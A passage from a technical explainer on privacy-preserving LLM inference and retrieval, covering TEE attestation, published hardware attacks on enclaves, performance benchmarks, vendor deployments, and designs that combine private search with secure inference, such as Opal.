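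*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, also describes a layout with a single TEE, in which only the accelerator holds the key and the main processor just passes encrypted data along. Fewer components have to be trusted, but the accelerator has to do all the work on the plaintext that the main processor would otherwise do.

### Checking the evidence

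Before it sends a prompt, the hospital's program asks the server for evidence and includes a fresh random number in the request. The main processor signs a report with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs a second report with a key derived from one that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory. The hospital's program then checks each item in the reports. This exchange is called attestation.

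| Item | What the hospital's program expects | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the processor's report | A certificate chain ending at Intel or AMD | Someone forged the report |
| Firmware version | One without known flaws | An old security hole is still open |
| Debug mode | Off | The operator can watch the program run |
| Measurement | The value of an approved software image | The server runs different software |
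| Random number | The one it just sent | Someone is replaying an old report |
| Public key | The one the server offers for encryption | Someone is sitting in the middle |
| GPU report | NVIDIA's certificate, confidential mode on | The GPU is fake or unprotected |

Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype of this exchange at Stanford with an H100 and an AMD processor (*Mind the Trust Gap*). Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, partly because the program had to contact verification services at Microsoft's cloud and NVIDIA. The hospital's assistant could attest once and then make all six model calls over the same connection, as long as they went to the same machine. If several agents worked together, each would need checking.

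### Exchanging keys and sealing the reply

The hospital and the confidential virtual machine now need a shared key that the operator can't learn, even though the operator carries all their messages. They can agree on one with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a small example, everyone knows the numbers 47 and 5. The hospital picks the secret 4 and sends 5⁴ modulo 47, which is 14. The virtual machine picks the secret 7 and sends 5⁷ modulo 47, which is 11. The hospital then computes 11⁴ modulo 47, the virtual machine computes 14⁷ modulo 47, and both get the shared key, 24. The operator sees 14 and 11, but with numbers of realistic size it couldn't work out the secrets or the shared key.

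The operator could still replace the 11 with its own number to pose as the virtual machine, but the hospital's program would notice the swap because the processor's signed report includes the 11. Both sides pick new secrets for each session, so someone who steals a long-term key later can't decrypt old conversations.

The assistant encrypts its prompt with the shared key. The virtual machine decrypts it, splits it into tokens and encrypts the tokens for the GPU. The GPU runs the model and returns each new token encrypted, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer for the hospital. The KV cache, from which Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts, stays in the GPU's protected memory. The operator still sees the sizes and timing of the messages.

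Hiding the user's data from the provider depends on the prompt staying encrypted until it is inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider can instead decrypt the prompt before passing it to the TEE. Such a service can still protect the model's weights from the provider, but not the user's data.

### What attestation proves

If every check succeeds, the hospital knows that a processor with a genuine manufacturer's key signed a statement about a confidential virtual machine. The statement covers the software the machine started with, its firmware version and its public key. It does not prove that the data is safe.

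The measured code may contain bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list mistakes in how the server reads its input and flaws in third-party components such as Linux or PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Exploiting one after the machine has started doesn't change the measurement, so attestation can't reveal the intrusion. Attestation also can't show where the machine is, who has physical access to it, or whether the model's answer is right. The operator can switch the machine off at any time.

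A measurement is also useful only to the extent that the reader knows what the measured software does. A server that logged every prompt would produce a valid report. Biderman and colleagues' demonstration had this problem because it used closed-source virtual machine code on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it matches the measured image. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical image, so the model company can publish its image and the hospital or an auditor can rebuild it and compare hashes. Without this check, whoever builds the image could add code that isn't in the source. The server code can be public even though the model is secret, because the weights arrive separately in encrypted form.

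### Public logs of software images

A hospital with one supplier could keep its own list of approved images, but a phone that connects to thousands of frequently updated servers usually needs a transparency log. The company adds the hash of every image it releases to a public list from which it can't remove entries, and the phone refuses any server whose measurement isn't on the list. The company could still release bad software, but it couldn't secretly give one targeted user a special version, because that image's hash would have to be on the public list.

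The phone doesn't have to download the list. With four entries h₁ to h₄, the log publishes a single root hash,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To show that h₃ is in the log, the company sends the phone h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The phone computes the root and compares it with the published one. For a million entries, this takes only 20 hashes. Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. A dishonest log could still show different roots to different people, so phones or independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. VeriSimplePIR's clients have to compare digests for the same reason.

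### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA reports overheads in the low single digits. Other teams have measured anything from nothing to more than a third.

| Study | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, Google Cloud | 7-billion-weight model; 30-billion-weight model | 15%; 17% |
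| Biderman and colleagues | One H100, Azure | 3-billion-weight model; 32-billion-weight model | 22%; 0.3% |
| Yin and Wang (2026), *The Serialized Bridge* | One B300 | 27-billion-weight model at high load; 120-billion-weight model at low load | 13%; 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200s | 8-billion-weight model with standard software, one GPU; 229-billion-weight model with tuned software, four GPUs | 34–39%; 1.5% |

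The first three teams work at ETH Zurich, Mozilla and Stanford. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies sell software for confidential computing. The Mozilla team gives its losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the slower, confidential figure, while the table divides by the ordinary one. In that team's tests, the first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive, and the team suggests reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

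The GPU itself hardly slows down in confidential mode. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300, which took 7.03 seconds normally and 7.04 seconds in confidential mode. The delay comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. A single program's transfers to the GPU dropped from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second, and transfers that normally overlap ran one at a time.

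Each instruction sent to the GPU also takes a fixed amount of extra time, which Asad and Grunseid measured at about 12 microseconds. In their test with a 9-billion-weight model, a popular program for serving models sent about 185 instructions per step, and the time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. A larger model spends longer on each step, so the same 2-millisecond delay is a smaller share of the total. This probably explains most of the difference between Biderman and colleagues' two models.

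Changing software settings can recover much of the speed lost in confidential mode. Serving programs normally prepare the next step while they copy out the results of the last. In confidential mode the copies can't overlap with other work, and trying to overlap them only adds work. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 produced 4,522 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. Switching off the overlap raised the confidential figure to 4,104. Most of these results come from single runs, so the cause of the slowdown is better established than its exact size.

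The hospital's 140 GB model would fit on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. The remaining 43 GB could hold the KV caches of about 13 patients at 3.3 GB each. An agent often waits for a search or a tool, and a busy server may move its cache out of the GPU during the wait. Bringing the cache back would take about 0.3 seconds in confidential mode, compared with 0.06 seconds outside it. Yin and Wang ran a harsher test that moved caches back and forth constantly. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but only to 413 with the overlap switched off.

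A TEE can run a language model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models in TEEs on Intel processors, which reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by up to 20%. The 70-billion-parameter version needed two processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. They also ran a full retrieval pipeline, including its search database, inside a TEE with about 7% overhead.

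### Several GPUs at once

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the hospital's model would need at least two. These GPUs would exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On H100 servers, NVIDIA protects this traffic by giving the whole group of GPUs to one customer. Blackwell servers encrypt it instead, so the operator can divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two B300s in the same confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the speed of a transfer from the virtual machine to a GPU.

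Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. The effect depends on how the GPUs share the work. If they split every layer, they have to exchange results at each one, which creates a lot of traffic when the model reads a long prompt. For a model with 229 billion weights split this way, the loss rose from 9% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. A different model whose attention layers weren't split lost 11% on the shorter prompts and 2% on the longer ones.

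The loss is larger when answers are short. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048. The loss is therefore high for agents such as the hospital's assistant, which sends prompts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and often gets back only a short request for the next search. That is a good reason to keep the assistant's model on one GPU if it fits.

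Using groups of GPUs also means relying on operator software that attestation doesn't cover. This software sets up the groups and controls where the NVLink switches send data, and Yin and Wang note that customers can't verify it or its routing tables. Neither team measured confidential traffic between separate machines.

### Reading the memory from outside

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the data but can tell when a value repeats. Suppose a program keeps writing the answer to a yes-or-no question to one address and the ciphertexts are A, A, B, A. The third answer must differ from the others, and knowing any one of them reveals all four. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB. Intel changed the encryption to protect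 up to 1 TB.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this in *TEE.fail* in October 2025. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. From a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted the key that certifies its attestation reports. With that key, they could sign a false report that any software on any computer was running in a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU report from a different computer while running the work without protection. One of their targets was dstack, the Phala software that Yin and Wang used in their speed tests. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

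Two other attacks from the same autumn also need physical access. WireTap records memory traffic in a similar way on Intel servers with an older type of memory. Battering RAM uses a device that redirects memory accesses, so the processor reads or writes encrypted data at the wrong address. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites Battering RAM and TEE.fail along with attacks that disturb the processor's voltage.

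Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are out of scope, because they expect the data centre to provide physical security. That is consistent with their documentation, but many customers use TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. For the hospital, a TEE at a large cloud company still protects against other customers, intruders and administrators who work remotely. It doesn't protect against a company willing to open its own servers, and that risk is much greater with a small or anonymous operator.

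Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Some services now also check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. This makes a key stolen from an unknown computer useless, but users must again place some trust in whoever runs the data centre and keeps the list.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, a software-only attack that runs code on the security processor inside AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, known as Milan. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker can then forge attestation reports, including ones that claim the latest firmware, so checking the reported firmware version doesn't help. The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. A cautious client can refuse reports from Milan processors.

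Attestation also depends on cryptography, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list advances in breaking standard algorithms among the risks. An attacker who broke the signature algorithm could forge attestation reports. The two companies also warn that a thief could copy encrypted model weights now and decrypt them once a method exists.

### What companies have deployed

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It ran on Apple chips in Apple data centres. Apple set five requirements: the servers keep no data after answering, technical measures enforce the privacy promises, no administrator can get special access to a running server, attackers can't single out one user's requests, and outside researchers can check all of this. Apple devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has published.

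Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes extending the service to Google's data centres for demanding work, including tasks in which the model uses tools. The servers there combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan, a security chip designed by Google. Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the host machines (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple wants this software open to inspection because it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop an attacker who controls the host. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

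For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent roots of trust. A root of trust is the chip or key at which a chain of signatures starts. InfoQ (2026) notes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough. An attacker who had extracted an Intel key, for example, could forge Intel's report but not the other vendor's. The two reports must come from the same machine, because TEE.fail showed that an attacker can borrow a GPU report from another one. Apple also keeps a log of all the Google hardware in its fleet, and it can add entries to the log but not change old ones. Apple presents the log as a defence against supply-chain tampering, and it should also make keys stolen from computers outside the fleet useless.

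Google has run a similar service, *Private AI Compute*, for its own products since November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, processors that Google designs for AI. According to InfoQ (2025), key parts of the service run in TEEs on AMD processors, and Google's servers attest to one another before exchanging data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the service discards prompts and answers when the session ends and routes requests through relays that hide the user's internet address. Google designs the TPUs, runs the servers and writes the software, so users have fewer independent parties to rely on than with Apple's extension.

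Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. The system runs features such as message summaries in confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs, sends requests through a relay run by another company, and records its software images in an outside log.

Google's cloud customers may soon be able to use confidential TPUs. In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx. AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). The AMD host processor checks each TPU's identity and settings, then gives it direct access to protected memory. That could avoid much of the copying that slows confidential GPUs, and Google claims a near-zero loss of speed. The chip's 216 GB of memory, reported in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, is enough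 for the hospital's whole model. But Google had not published important security details, and according to its documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page listed the TPU 8tx as "coming soon".

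## How can private search and secure inference be joined without a leak between them?

Retrieved passages can reveal a question that the search itself kept private. In step 3 of the hospital's task, private information retrieval (PIR) keeps the library's operator from learning that the assistant is asking about fluconazole and warfarin. The program then puts the five passages it found into a prompt. If those passages reach the model's host as plaintext, the host could work out the question from their discussion of antifungal drugs, blood thinners and bleeding, even if the question itself stayed encrypted.

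*GoldenRetriever* has this gap by design. Its search server works on an encrypted query and learns nothing, but the company that runs the model holds the only decryption key and reads the selected documents in full. The client also encrypts its query for that company, so the company could read the query if it obtained the message.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, finds that research is moving from whether encrypted search is possible to whether pipelines can be made private from end to end with acceptable overhead.

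### When two safe parts make a safe whole

Cryptographers usually reason about a combined system by replacing each part with an ideal version. An ideal search is an imaginary trusted machine that takes a query, returns the five best passages and gives the library's operator only a short list of facts, called the leakage, such as when the search happened and how large the messages were. A security proof for a real protocol shows that someone who knew only the leakage could forge messages that the operator couldn't tell from the real ones, so the operator learns nothing more from the real messages than from the leakage. Ideal inference also has leakage, usually the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

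With both parts replaced, the remaining question is what happens between them. The whole is as safe as its parts on two conditions. Whatever passes from the search to the model must stay protected on the way, and the program's control flow must not depend on secrets. *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on running neural networks in trusted hardware, spells out the second condition. Branches, the number of times a loop runs and the memory addresses that a program reads may depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. The total is then

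total leakage = L_search(q) + L_inference(p) + L_joint,

where q is the query and p is the whole prompt, including the passages. The plus signs mean that an observer can hold all three lists at once. L_joint covers everything in between: the passages themselves if they travel as plaintext, the number and order of the calls, and anything that a change of format reveals. If the library and the model's host are separate companies, each gets only its own share of the total unless they collude.

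Small chances of failure add up in the same way. If an attacker has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of telling each real part from its ideal version, two parts and a million requests raise this to at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁷, which is still negligible. The two proofs also have to cover the same kind of adversary. If the search withstands a malicious server but the inference is safe only against a semi-honest one, the whole pipeline is safe only against semi-honest servers.

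The combined pipeline can leak the question even when both proofs are correct. Suppose the search returns every passage that scores above 0.8 instead of a fixed five. PIR hides the query, and the inference protocol hides the prompt but reveals its length, as its proof allows. If seven passages match the question about fluconazole and warfarin, they add 2,800 tokens to the prompt. The library is public, so the model's host can run a thousand likely questions through the same search and keep those with exactly seven matches. The length seemed harmless to reveal when the inference protocol was analyzed alone, but the search makes it depend on the secret question. The pipeline can prevent this by always returning the same number of passages and padding each to the same length.

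### Four ways to build the hospital's assistant

In the first design, the hospital's own computer connects the search to the model. It searches both collections privately, decrypts the results and sends them to a model that runs under secure inference. This connection is easy to protect because the hospital already trusts its own computer, but that computer has to run the whole agent program, store the search hints and stay online for all six steps. If the hospital used an open model, it could also run the model itself. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes such a system, with an encrypted search in the cloud and the answer written locally, and notes that it needs more computing power on the user's side.

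The second design runs the search program, the embedding model and the language model on plaintext inside trusted execution environments (TEEs, also called enclaves). The hospital checks their attestation once and sends in its question. The records stay on an ordinary disk, and the search program reads them through oblivious RAM (ORAM) to hide which ones it reads.

The third design never puts the passages back together. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Pisces*, describe a version for a user with a secret question and a server with secret documents:

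1. Both sides shorten their embeddings to strings of bits, and a filter picks out the documents whose strings resemble the query's.
2. They compute the exact similarity scores for these candidates with secure multi-party computation (MPC).
3. They sort the scores without revealing them, and the user learns only the numbers of the best chunks.
4. A variant of PIR fetches these chunks as secret shares, one for the user and one for the server, so neither side can read them.
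5. The shares go straight into a language model that runs under MPC.

A parallel keyword search works the same way. On 71,363 chunks, slightly more than the hospital's records, the embedding search took 7.9 seconds and transferred about 556 MB to return ten results. It found 81% of the chunks an unprotected search would have returned. On 1.8 million chunks, the embedding search took 161 seconds and the keyword search took 266. All tests ran on a single desktop-class machine, so a real network would add delay. With both searches, accuracy stayed within 1.87 percentage points of the unprotected version.

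Pisces also shows why it matters to state what a protocol leaks. Its filter protocol gives the server the set of candidate chunks in plaintext. Those chunks resemble the query, so the server learns roughly what the user is asking about. On the larger collections the filter cut traffic by only about two thirds, which suggests that the candidates are a large part of the collection and that one search reveals little. Several searches on related subjects would narrow down the subject. The user also learns the index numbers of the best chunks, although the paper's stated goal is to hide from the user which documents the search retrieved.

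Liang and colleagues measured the search but not the generation of an answer. *Puma*, one of the systems that could run the model under MPC, needs up to five minutes per token, or about a day for a 300-token answer. *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026) calls cryptographic inference too slow to be practical for real retrieval systems. The third design makes most sense when neither the user nor the model company may see the documents, as with a publisher's paid archive. The hospital is searching its own records, so it doesn't need a design that hides them from the user.

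In the fourth design, the assistant runs in an enclave as in the second design and reads the hospital's records through ORAM, but it searches the medical library as an ordinary PIR client. The library needs no special hardware, doesn't have to hand over a copy of its collection, and can't see the query even if someone breaks the enclave's attestation. One enclave could also use a single copy of Amora's 167 MB download for every hospital it serves. A publisher worried that PIR clients see too much might accept this design, because attestation would let it check that the program in the enclave discards everything except the results.

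| Design | What the library's operator sees | What the operator of the records server sees | What the model's host sees | Where readable text exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client in the middle | Encrypted requests of fixed size | Reads along random paths | An encrypted prompt and its length | On the hospital's computer, and in an enclave if the model runs in one |
| 2. Enclaves over ORAM | Nothing, once it has supplied a copy | Reads along random paths | Encrypted messages and their timing | Inside the enclaves |
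| 3. Shares throughout | Random-looking shares; in Pisces, also the candidate set | Reads along random paths | Random-looking shares and the prompt's length | The passages at the library, the records and answer at the hospital |
| 4. Mixture | Encrypted requests from an enclave | Reads along random paths | Encrypted messages and their timing | Inside the enclaves |

### Choosing the best passages when nobody can see the scores

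In the first design, the hospital's computer decrypts the scores and ranks them. If the scores stay hidden, picking the best five requires a separate protocol. In an ordinary sorting program, each comparison depends on the result of the last, so the sequence of comparisons would reveal the order. Sorting methods with a fixed sequence of comparisons avoid this, but they need thousands of rounds of messages.

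*Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of rounds by making every comparison at once. Its system, PPRoute, picks the most suitable language model for a prompt that the routing service can't read, but the same method can select passages. It finds the best two of five hidden scores as follows.

| Hidden score | 62 | 91 | 45 | 88 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
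| Number of other scores it beats | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Beats at least 5 − 2 = 3? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The servers compare each score with all the others in parallel. Each comparison gives a secret-shared 0 or 1, and each server adds up its own shares to get its shares of the counts in the second row, without sending any messages. A final comparison with 3 gives the last row, which is also secret-shared. Two equal scores at the cut-off would both fail the test, so a pipeline that must always return five passages needs a rule for ties.

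Wu and colleagues compared methods for picking the best four entries from a small pool, over a very fast connection:

| Method | Rounds of messages | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting network | 28,682 | 1.2 MB | 43.5 seconds |
| Improved bubble sort | 6,976 | 0.3 MB | 10.6 seconds |
| Finding the maximum four times | 130 | 25.0 MB | 0.60 seconds |
| All comparisons at once | 52 | 10.0 MB | 0.25 seconds |

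With a 50-millisecond round trip, 52 rounds would take 2.6 seconds and the sorting network's 28,682 rounds about 24 minutes. But the 52-round method needs a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of candidates. A hundred candidates need about 10,000 comparisons, while the hospital's 65,536 chunks would need more than four billion. The method therefore has to follow a first stage that takes less work and narrows the candidates, such as a filter or a choice of cluster.

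The servers now hold a hidden 0 or 1 for each passage. Dropping the passages marked 0 right away would show which ones were selected, so the servers can first shuffle the passages into an order that none of them knows, then reveal the marks and keep the passages marked 1. *SecureRouter* (2026), which also chooses among models, keeps the selected model's index in secret shares and loads the matching weights by oblivious transfer, a protocol for fetching one of several items without revealing which.

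Homomorphic encryption (HE) makes ranking even harder. *GoldenRetriever* therefore selects every document whose score exceeds a threshold, which takes one test per document. With 100 documents per query and 20 processor cores, this took 1,052 seconds, compared with 16,580 for encrypted ranking and 3.7 without encryption. For 1,000 documents it took 4,361 seconds, and at that rate the medical library's million passages would take about 50 days. The search found both relevant documents for every query at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, but only half of them at 0.7. The other documents in the test came from unrelated questions, so relevant passages would be harder to separate in real collections, which contain many passages on nearly the same subject.

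The embedding model is another possible place to join search and inference. The hospital runs its own, but a company might want to keep its embedding model secret. Wu and colleagues ran a small embedding model under MPC on texts of up to 256 tokens, and the run took 189 seconds. After they replaced softmax and GELU with simpler functions and retrained the model, it took 7.4 seconds. In their routing tests, the system chose models almost as well as it did without encryption.

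### Tokens that nobody may read

A language model takes tokens as input, and an ordinary tokeniser can't process text hidden from everyone. The simplest solution is to tokenise the documents beforehand with the language model's own tokeniser. *GoldenRetriever* stores each document as a row of token numbers of fixed length. The server multiplies each row by its hidden 0 or 1, so the selected documents keep their numbers and the others become rows of zeros. It then sends on all the rows, because leaving any out would reveal the selection. For the medical library, with 400 tokens per passage, it would send 400 million numbers for every search.

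The encryption is approximate, so the hidden 1 may really be 0.98. Token number 41,250 would become 40,425, a completely different token. To correct this, *GoldenRetriever* first applies a polynomial that pulls values near 0 or 1 much closer to them:

f(x) = 35x⁴ − 84x⁵ + 70x⁶ − 20x⁷.

For x = 0.98 the result is about 0.9999947, so the token number becomes 41,249.78, which rounds to 41,250. The polynomial is accurate enough for the 60,000-token vocabulary the paper assumes. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, and with the same 2% error, token numbers above about 94,000 could round to the wrong token. A model with a vocabulary that large would need a higher-degree polynomial and therefore more encrypted multiplications.

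The model first looks up each token's list of numbers in a large table. If the table is secret, as it is for a proprietary model, the client can't do this itself. A server that holds only shares of the token number can't read the right row directly either. Many MPC systems therefore represent each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the servers multiply this list by the table. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, five passages of 400 tokens each would become about 256 million secret-shared numbers.

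A tokeniser running inside an enclave may reveal the text through the memory addresses it uses. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokeniser splits each word into characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair with the highest priority in a fixed table, until no more pairs can be joined. In an example from *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tokeniser processes "BPE" and the space before it by joining the space to "B", then "P" to "E". Each attempt to join a pair reads a particular table entry, and the tables stay in the same place while the server runs. An operator can therefore send a few prompts of its own to learn where each entry is, then follow the joins for everyone else's prompts. The TDXRay attack did this on Intel's TDX and reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the original text, although all the memory stayed encrypted.

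Putting the tables in a tree-shaped ORAM stops the attack but makes the tokeniser 19.3 times slower, and users wait on average 3.1 times as long for the first token. Lee and colleagues use an older kind, square-root ORAM. It keeps the table's entries and some dummies in a secret order, and each lookup reads a single slot that the program hasn't read before. If the program needs an entry again, it gets the entry from a small local store and reads a dummy slot to hide the repeat. When the dummies run out, it has to reshuffle the whole table. The lookups alone make the tokeniser 3.6 times slower, but with reshuffling it is 114 times slower.

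Tokeniser tables never change, so OTRO can keep several copies, each in its own secret order. One copy answers lookups while the others are reshuffled. OTRO also splits a long prompt into pieces, so the GPU can work on one piece while the tokeniser prepares the next. With long prompts, three of the four models that Lee and colleagues tested produced their first token as quickly as with an unprotected tokeniser. The operator can still see the prompt's length and the rounded number of lookups.

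### Changing from one form of protection to another

A pipeline that uses different techniques for search and inference has to convert data between them without anyone reading it. Suppose the secret value is 84, split into a share of 443 held by the user and a share of 641 held by the server, which add up to 84 modulo 1,000. To continue under homomorphic encryption, Liang and colleagues have the user encrypt 443 and send it to the server, which adds 641 to the encrypted number. The server then holds an encryption of 84 and has learned nothing.

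This works directly only if the encryption also wraps around at 1,000. The CKKS scheme, which works with approximate numbers, would give 1,084, and the server would have to remove the extra 1,000 under encryption. That is slow because it requires a comparison. The conversion is optional in Pisces, and the shares can enter MPC inference as they are.

To convert in the other direction, a server that holds an encryption of 84 adds a random number, say 359, and sends the result to the user. The user decrypts it to get 443 and the server keeps −359, which is 641 modulo 1,000, so they again hold shares of 84. With an enclave, the conversion is simpler because each party just sends its share through an encrypted channel and the enclave adds them. The plaintext then exists inside the enclave, so the total leakage includes whatever an attacker can extract from the enclave. *GoldenRetriever*'s gap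 could be closed in a similar way, by keeping its decryption key and the model in an attested enclave, although the search would be as slow as before.

The retrieved text must also have a fixed length. If the hospital always sends five chunks, each padded to 400 tokens, every search adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, however much text it found. The padding mustn't affect the answer, so the model gives those positions almost no weight in attention. Under MPC or homomorphic encryption, the list of padded positions has to stay hidden too, because it shows where each chunk ends. The model spends as much computation on padding as on real text.

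### Opal, a complete pipeline in enclaves

*Opal*, published in April 2026 by Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, is the most complete version of the second design. It is a long-term memory for personal assistants that stores a user's emails, messages, meetings and documents and answers questions about them. According to the paper, a major AI provider has evaluated Opal and is considering its techniques for a service with millions of users.

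Compass and similar systems search by embedding alone, with a fixed number of ORAM reads. This often falls short for personal data, because questions like "What did Alice say about the budget last Monday?" depend on names and dates, which embeddings capture poorly. Unprotected memory systems handle such questions by following links in a knowledge graph of people, events and documents, and the number of links depends on the question. Over ORAM, a variable number of reads would reveal something about the question. Always making the maximum number of reads would avoid this but make every question slow.

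Opal keeps the part that depends on the question inside trusted memory. It uses three enclaves, one for the controller, one for the embedding model and one for the language model. An untrusted disk holds two ORAM stores, one with embeddings and one with text. The controller's own memory holds a small knowledge graph with no content, only identifiers for people, projects, sources, dates and chunks. Opal builds it from existing information, such as the sender of an email, without calling a language model. A question then goes through these steps:

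1. The language model picks out filters, here "Alice" and last Monday's date.
2. The controller follows the filters through its graph and gets a list of permitted chunks.
3. The embedding model turns the question into an embedding.
4. The controller scores the permitted chunks using compressed embeddings in its memory.
5. It fetches 200 full embeddings from the first ORAM store in one batch and ranks them again.
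6. It fetches the best ten chunks from the second store, also in one batch.
7. The language model writes the answer.

The controller always fetches 200 embeddings, and the filters change only which ones. Because it gets only one attempt, it applies a filter strictly only if the language model is confident about it. If too few chunks remain, it drops the filters for person, project and source type, in that order, and widens the date range. It also follows links between source types, since the answer to a question about a meeting may be in a follow-up email.

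### Maintenance that leaves no trace

A memory that grows every day needs maintenance, but separate maintenance reads would show the operator when a user had been active. Every ORAM access brings extra blocks into the enclave along with the ones it needs. Opal does its maintenance on these blocks while they are there, a technique called "oblivious dreaming".

Old items expire after a certain number of operations, which Opal sets to

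lifetime = N / (w · c · (1 + (1 − w) · ln K)).

Here N is the intended size of the store, w is the share of operations that add data, c is the number of chunks per item, and K is the number of chunks each question retrieves. With N = 300,000, w = 0.9, c = 1 and K = 10, an item's lifetime is about 271,000 operations. Reading an item resets its lifetime, so the formula shortens the lifetime when questions are frequent. All four numbers are public or follow from public statistics, so the lifetime reveals nothing about the content. Opal deletes an expired item when an ordinary access happens to fetch it.

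The clusters in the search index also drift as data is added and removed. When a cluster gets too large, the controller splits it using only the compressed embeddings in its memory, marks the affected items, and corrects each one the next time an access fetches it. Of 2.2 million corrections, only 5.7% moved an item to another cluster. In a replay of three years of data, accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for a method that made every correction immediately and didn't hide its accesses. Every fifth time the user adds something, the language model summarises recent items and stores the summary as a new item. Summaries made up 16.7% of the store but 39.6% of the retrieved chunks, so they seem to keep much of what later questions need.

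### Stopping the operator from restoring an old disk

Encryption doesn't stop an operator from replacing the disk with last week's copy, in what is called a rollback attack. Every block would decrypt correctly, but the hospital's assistant might read a medication list from before the patient started taking warfarin.

Opal's client therefore numbers its requests. After request 57, the enclave writes a record containing the number 57, a hash of each of the two ORAM stores, and a message authentication code (a short tag that only someone with the client's secret key can compute). If the operator then restores a disk from the time of request 41, the old record carries a valid tag but the wrong number, and the enclave stops. It also rejects any request whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted.

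The protection is weaker after a crash. The controller keeps the graph and the ORAM's position map in memory and saves an encrypted copy only periodically. It can restore the last saved copy, but later changes may be lost, so a hospital would need to keep its own log of recent changes and re-enter them. The client also has to store the request number safely. Kaviani and colleagues treat a user's devices as a single client and leave open how several devices would share the number.

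### Opal's security game

The proof for Opal applies the composition argument to a complete system. It takes the form of a game between an attacker, who controls everything outside the enclaves, and a challenger, who runs Opal:

1. The challenger secretly tosses a coin.
2. The attacker chooses two collections of equal size, perhaps one from a patient on warfarin and one from a patient with eczema. The challenger loads one of them, depending on the coin.
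3. The attacker repeatedly chooses a pair of requests, one for each collection. Both must have the same permitted leakage, so it can pair a question with a question but not with an upload. The challenger carries out the one that matches the coin, and the attacker watches all the traffic and may tamper with it.
4. The attacker guesses the coin.

The attacker wins by guessing the coin correctly or by making Opal accept a wrong result. Kaviani and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most negligibly above one half, and that its chance of causing an undetected error is negligible.

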